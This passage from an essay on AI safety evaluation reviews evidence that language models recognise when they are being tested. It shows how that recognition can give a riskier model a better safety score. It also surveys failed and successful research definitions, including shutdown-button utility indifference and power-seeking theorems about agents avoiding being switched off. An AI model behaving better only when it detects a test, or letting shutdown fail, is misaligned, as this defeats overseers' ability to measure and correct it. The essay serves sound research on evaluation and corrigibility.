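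More recent benchmarks seem able to separate safety from ability, at least for particular faults. In Chen and colleagues' study, safety scores rose for all ten failures while the models' scores for following instructions fell. That would be hard to explain if the safety benchmarks measured only ability. But greater ability can also improve a safety score by helping a model recognise that it is being tested, which Ren's method wasn't designed to detect.

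### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an image classifier, which treats a photograph the same way whether or not it is part of a benchmark, a language model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the evidence from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of evaluation runs. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested at a rate that rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are a lower limit on how often the models recognized a test, because a model can notice one without mentioning it.

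Needham and colleagues (2025) showed nine models transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

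Li and colleagues updated the experiment with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models, choosing the questions that worked best for each model. Among the models they tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest did best. Anthropic's results spanned the full range, rising from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. All three companies have since replaced their flagships, so today's models may well do better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

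Part of this may be recognition of style. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked was more inclined to accept a conversation as real if Claude had written the answers than if GPT or Gemini had. The writer accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, and the researchers could correct for only some of this effect. The experiment also shows what models can do when asked, which may differ from what they think about unprompted. But several studies have changed the activations linked to test recognition and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed too, so recognising a test can affect what a model does.

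A model's ability to notice tests can greatly affect its score. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of tempting situations in real use and model B in 6%, but both behave perfectly whenever they notice a test. If A notices 90% of tests and B notices 50%, A will misbehave in 1% of tests and B in 3%, so the more dangerous model will get the better score. If the next version of A notices 95% of tests, its measured rate will halve even if it behaves the same in real use.

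On ImageNet, harder images lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, so the models' ranking stayed the same. Test recognition, however, varies from model to model, so it can change the ranking as well as the scores.

### The conditions that alignment meets

DARPA's referee could score a transcription because someone knew which words the speaker had said. Alignment researchers have known answers like this for planted behaviours, as in AuditBench, and for narrow faults such as obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. Their answers are less reliable for excessive praise, where even experienced teachers agree only moderately. They have no such answers for a model's hidden aims unless they planted those aims themselves.

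Speech researchers also had plenty of errors to count. A system that gets one word in ten wrong makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 words, which is enough to detect a small improvement. Common AI faults like sycophancy are also frequent enough to measure this way. But the failures that worry people most may be very rare, and a test that finds none provides little information about them. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent cases without one. Those cases must also resemble real use, which testers can't safely arrange for the worst failures.

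How much this matters depends on the decision. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs only the ranking, which benchmarks have been good at providing. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the score itself, to know how often the model will misbehave. Image classifiers lost more than ten points when Recht and colleagues repeated the test as carefully as they could. An error that large did little harm to people choosing an architecture, but it would be disastrous in a safety limit.

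DARPA also had a referee who wasn't competing, and it could require everyone to share their methods. AI companies run many of the tests on their own models and decide what to publish. This condition is the easiest to meet, because it takes money and agreement more than new science. A public body could keep fresh test cases secret, run them on every company's models and publish the rankings. It would also have to measure how often each model recognised the tests. Li and colleagues, who include two researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, have released their software for measuring this.

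## What happens when a field adopts the wrong definition

Recht and colleagues measured how far off ImageNet scores were by building a second test set to the same instructions. The same method can't expose a bad definition, because the second test would repeat the fault. The fault shows up only when people try to use the results, and by then a field may have spent years on them. Research on data privacy had a good definition early, which makes it easier to see what went wrong in other fields.

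### Differential privacy, a definition that lasted

Hospitals and census offices want to publish statistics without revealing anything about any one person. For a long time they relied on ad hoc methods, such as deleting names or publishing only totals. Deleting names fails when someone can match the ages and postcodes to another list that includes names. Totals can also reveal private information. If a hospital reports 130 patients with HIV on Monday and 131 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that the only change was one new patient learns that patient's status. With enough accurate totals, an attacker can reconstruct much of the underlying data.

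Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, had a trusted server add carefully chosen random noise to each true answer. Researchers now state the resulting guarantee as follows. Take any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

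P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S].

If ε is small, the output would have been almost as likely with a different record in place of yours, so an observer can learn very little about you from it, whatever else they know.

One person can change a count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average. That hardly matters for a count of 30,000, but it makes a count of 12 useless.

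Privacy losses add up over repeated questions. The probabilities for separate answers multiply, so the exponents add, and ten answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1.

| Answers at ε = 0.1 each | Total ε | Largest change in the odds | The 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 30 | 3 | 20 times | 95.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |

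A data holder can therefore set a total "privacy budget" in advance and divide it among questions. A budget of 1 split evenly over 100 questions gives each answer ε = 0.01 and an average error of 100. Researchers later proved tighter bounds on the total loss for people who accept a tiny probability of a larger one.

Researchers replaced ad hoc anonymisation with differential privacy mainly because it lets them calculate the combined risk of separate data releases. An attacker may identify someone by combining two datasets that contain no names, and with the older methods nobody could calculate that risk beforehand. Two groups that use differential privacy can simply add their privacy losses. The guarantee also follows from the added noise, so a data holder doesn't have to wait to see whether attackers succeed.

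Differential privacy is a narrow definition. It doesn't settle how large ε should be, which remains a judgement about how much privacy is worth. It also doesn't stop others from learning about you by studying people like you. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge smokers more whether or not they took part.

Differential privacy needs a clear definition of a single record. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the texts used to train language models overlap so much that nobody can draw clear boundaries between data points. If 20 documents contain the same secret, protecting each document with ε = 0.1 guarantees only ε = 2 for the secret, which allows an observer's odds that the secret was in the training data to change by a factor of up to 7.4.

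### Robustness to small changes in an image

In 2013 researchers showed that they could alter a photograph so slightly that a person saw no difference, and an accurate image classifier would give it a different label. Many others set out to build classifiers that resist such changes, and they needed a definition of success. The usual one is a game. The attacker receives an image x with the correct label y and looks for the change δ that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible:

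maximise L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ no greater than c.

The score is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Under a common rule, each pixel can change by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

Small changes can do this because they add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 150,000 numbers in an image by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adds the results. An attacker who changes every number by 0.03, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by 4.5. In a logistic classifier, that can raise the probability of "dog" from 12% to 92%.

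The game attracted a lot of work. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty recent papers that used essentially the same rules. The game used standard datasets, anyone could compute the score, and attackers could use the gradient of the loss to decide how to change each pixel. It also seemed to reveal something deep. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, and treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance.

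The score could overstate robustness. It depends on the worst possible change, which is very hard to compute in general, so researchers used an approximate search. If the best attack would fool a classifier on 60% of images and the search finds only half of those cases, the paper reports a 30% failure rate. Later studies showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than originally reported. Some papers reported more robustness against an attacker who could see inside the model than against one who couldn't, which can't be right, because the better-informed attacker can always use the other's attack.

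Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, whose work had helped start the field, had a more basic objection. They searched for a real product or system whose attacker would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example; actual attackers have other constraints.

| Attack | What the attacker has to preserve | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers can still enjoy the match | Crop the picture or film a television screen |
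| Sending spam as an image | The advertisement stays readable | Draw the whole image from scratch |
| Getting malware past a detector | The program still does its damage | Rewrite or encrypt the code |
| Getting a banned person past a camera and guards | The face looks real | Wear any convincing disguise |
| Unlocking a stolen phone by its face scan | Nothing | Show the phone anything at all |

The papers' most common example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues observed that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. The measure also wasn't a good stand-in for what people notice. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it counts as a large change because nearly every pixel takes a new value.

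Seven years later, Rando and colleagues reported that the small-change problem was still largely unsolved after a decade of work. The title of their paper, published at a leading conference in 2026, applies the argument to the whole field. Security researchers had by then moved on to language models, where an attacker can type anything and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Other language models usually judge whether an attack succeeded, and people still find the strongest attacks by hand.

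Despite this history, Rando and colleagues want more narrow definitions. They think a paper should make clear whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. For understanding, they prefer small, exact problems, because researchers who can't solve those are unlikely to solve vague ones. They acknowledge the objection that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real security. They also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

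This is evidence against the view, shared by Ngo and Marks, that a bad metric is worse than none. The small-change score was a bad measure of security, and most of the damage came from papers that presented it as a measure of security. But it was a fairly good test of whether anyone understood these failures, and without it researchers might have taken much longer to learn how little they understood.

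### Sparse autoencoders and the number they minimise

Interpretability researchers would like to list the concepts a network uses, but a single activation rarely corresponds to a single concept. Since 2023 many of them have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for the concepts. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a set of activations x as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. It first computes how strongly each feature is present,

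h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs the activations as x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training adjusts the W and b terms to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the numbers in h).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using many features. Suppose SAE A has an error of 4 and feature strengths that sum to 10, while SAE B has an error of 1 and a sum of 20. B has the lower loss at λ = 0.2 (5 against 6), but A has the lower loss at λ = 0.5 (9 against 11).

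Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the features with, so researchers used this trade-off to measure progress. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports that most new designs aimed for better reconstruction with the same number of active features. Their inventors usually presented that as the main result, while tests of interpretability were often secondary or inconclusive.

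Researchers knew the number had problems. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store a separate feature for every input and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, without explaining anything. The sparsity penalty also distorts features that overlap. If an SAE has one feature for "mammal" and one for "pig", a text about pigs activates both. The loss is lower if the SAE learns "pig" and "mammal except pig", because the same text then activates only one. In real SAEs, a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

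Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One measure tests whether changing some features can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. Better scores on the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on practical tasks. A design called Matryoshka did slightly worse on this trade-off, so anyone who compared designs only by reconstruction would have rejected it. But it was much better at separating concepts, and its lead grew with dictionary size.

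Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests, a task that safety researchers care about. They then tested the classifiers on different datasets with jailbreaks that the classifiers hadn't seen. The competing method was a linear probe on the raw activations, which takes little compute and is based on a decades-old idea.

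| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, including on new jailbreaks |
| One SAE feature | Couldn't fit even the training examples |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar requests, distinctly worse on the new ones |
| The same with an SAE trained further on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |

A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new data than one on the original activations, so the SAE seems to have lost relevant information. The team set fundamental SAE research aside for now and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. The team still found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in its own data, such as formatting that revealed which requests were harmful.

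Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that SAEs beat simpler methods on some datasets, but adding SAEs to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. Simple methods could also find the data flaws that SAEs found. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that newer SAE designs were better at reconstruction but no better at probing in difficult conditions.

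Marks replied that the DeepMind team had tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He thought the failure counted more against interpretability in general than against SAEs. One of the team answered that the decision rested on this experiment, several failed applications and known defects, and that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where they win.

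Both sides have a point, and their views moved closer together. Marks had always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering, loosely connected to a model's mechanisms. He agreed that people who expected a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should change their minds. The experiment is weak evidence about how good SAE features are, but strong evidence about whether to use them to detect harmful requests.

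Another result casts doubt on the measures themselves. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that in many settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, got reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks.

### A better score that was also noisier

SAEBench was meant to replace one misleading measure of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with several better ones. Chanin, who had helped build it, checked six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Two failed badly, and at some settings both gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. Scores on one of them averaged 0.094 at a standard setting, but two SAEs had to differ by at least 0.083 before a single run of each could reliably separate them.

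Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed clearly enough to distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those were the old reconstruction measures. Researchers could therefore choose the reconstruction measures, which were precise but measured the wrong thing, or noisier measures that were closer to what they wanted to know. The consistently clear results from reconstruction help to explain why researchers used it for so long. The most reliable alternative used 113 datasets, up from five in an earlier version, so some of the noise may come from limited money and effort.

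In October 2026 researchers still used the method widely, but with smaller ambitions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and asked researchers to distinguish four achievements. An SAE may recover a known structure, have features that people can describe, show how the model computes, or help with a task, and success at one doesn't imply success at another. In one comparison of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language, simple directions in the activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, though, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

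The DeepMind team changed its approach more generally. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for testing interpretability methods on objective tasks connected to a safety goal, and for no longer aiming for complete understanding. Marks proposes something similar for auditing.

### A button the machine doesn't mind

Alignment theorists had a less damaging failure in 2015. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They studied a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and pass the same behaviour on to any new system it builds. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the machine should prefer to keep the button intact.

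Utility indifference tries to achieve this with compensation. The machine has a normal utility function U_N and a shutdown utility function U_S, and it maximises

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + c, if somebody does.

The compensation c is the utility the machine would expect if nobody pressed its shutdown button, minus the utility it would expect from shutting down. Suppose a factory robot expects a utility of 100 from carrying on and 5 from shutting down. Without compensation, it would try to stop anyone from reaching the button. If c = 95 is added to the utility of shutting down, the robot expects 100 either way and has nothing to gain from interfering.

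Now suppose the robot has a brake that it uses only when shutting down, and removing the brake would raise normal output to 101. Shutdown would then go badly and be worth 0. But the compensation rises to 101, so the robot expects 101 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it removes the brake. It doesn't resist shutdown, but it has no reason to make sure shutdown works.

Soares and colleagues acknowledged that no proposal had yet met all their requirements and left the problem "wide-open". Theorists have since proved that indifference removes the incentive to control the button, and others have proved further theorems to guide the search for something better. So this definition did little harm. Soares and colleagues listed their requirements before they chose a formula, then reported where the formula fell short. It had no leaderboard, and no company seems to have relied on it.

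### Power-seeking theorems and their author's doubts

The power-seeking theorems had a wider influence. Many researchers had argued informally that almost any goal would give a capable machine a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. Critics thought this attributed human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter with a definition. They define the power of a state s as the agent's ability to achieve many different goals from there:

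POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over possible reward functions R.

V(s) is the value of the state under the best policy for R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in the state, which the agent can't influence. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay for good has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

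Their main theorem relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four places, one of which is "switched off", and only the final place matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to these places in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18, even if the agent has no human drives.

The conclusion depends on the environment having this structure. On a one-way street with four parking places, where the last is a dead end, a car keeps every option open by staying at the first place. But for three goals in four the best place is further on, so for most goals it is better to give up power.

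Ngo objected early on that the theorems were about the wrong kind of agent. He argued that an optimal policy in the real world would be impossibly complex and need unlimited computation, so it would be more like a cheat sheet than intelligence. Turner replied that a simplified case was the natural place to start. He later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that ignoring him was a serious error that made the work far less useful.

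Turner also came to think the paper had confused reward with an agent's goal. In training, reward changes a network's weights, but the resulting network need not aim at reward, so counting reward functions doesn't tell us how common various goals will be in trained systems. A 2022 sequel dropped the assumption of optimal policies. It showed that the key condition is that designers can redirect a decision process towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, which is also true of many imperfect agents. Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting, but he hesitated to publicise the sequel because it might reinforce worries about utility maximisation that he had come to see as subtly mistaken.

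Besides leading to wasted papers, a wrong definition can mislead people, because a theorem can make an argument more persuasive than its assumptions justify, especially to those who read only the title.

### What separated the good definition from the others

| Definition | Introduced | Main challenge | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 2006 | None to the core definition | In use, though hard to apply to web text |
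| Robustness to small changes | 2013 | 2018 | Unsolved, and defended as a research problem |
| SAE reconstruction and sparsity | 2023 | 2025 | In use for exploration, with disputed measures |
| Utility indifference | 2010 | 2015, with its inventor among the authors | One partial solution to an open problem |
| Power of optimal policies | 2019 | Almost at once, accepted by its author later | Replaced by a more general version |

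The definition of differential privacy starts from what an attacker might do and assumes the attacker could know anything. Lowering ε makes a person's record safer, however people use the output. Reducing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error helps only if the features are also useful, which nobody had checked. Privacy losses also add up by a proved rule, but there is no such rule for combining a robustness score or an interpretability score with anything else.

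These five cases are well known partly because of how they turned out, so we can't use them to estimate how often early definitions fail. But they suggest what makes correction quick. SAE researchers corrected course in about two years because a linear probe took little compute, anyone could run one, and the people most committed to SAEs ran the tests themselves. Image security researchers had no equally simple measure of real attacks for comparison. An alignment researcher who adopts a bad definition of hidden scheming may also have no such test, and would have to find the mistake by argument.

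A good definition can also stop fitting when its subject changes. Researchers once defined machine unlearning exactly, as making a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on a given data point. They found exact solutions for small classifiers. Developers of language models instead want to remove whole topics, such as knowledge of biological weapons, and the old definition doesn't cover that. A definition of alignment that fits today's chatbots might likewise fail to fit later AI systems.

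Even the failures produced much worth keeping. Researchers working on small changes learned to test each defence against attacks designed for it. The DeepMind team learned that plain linear probes are good enough to monitor models with little compute. The corrigibility paper listed requirements that later proposals still have to meet.

### Warning signs

Researchers could have found several of these faults early by looking for cases where the definition gives the wrong answer, as Shimi recommends. Gilmer and colleagues needed no new experiment to ask for one example of a real attacker who fitted the rules. Someone could have trained an SAE on a random network in the first year, or compared SAEs with linear probes from the start.

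Results that move in the wrong direction are another sign. Some defences seemed stronger against better-informed attackers, and some SAEs scored lower after more training. In both cases the measurement was at fault, and a simple plot would have shown it.

Early objections are a weaker sign. Ngo was right about optimal policies, but nearly every new definition draws objections, and a field that dropped definitions at the first objection would have none. An objection deserves more weight when it comes with a case anyone can check, such as a stop sign with a bag over it.

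It also helps to ask whether a perfect score guarantees the property being measured. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could get a perfect score and still explain nothing. A server that answers every question with pure noise is useless, but its perfect privacy score is accurate because its answers reveal nothing about the data.
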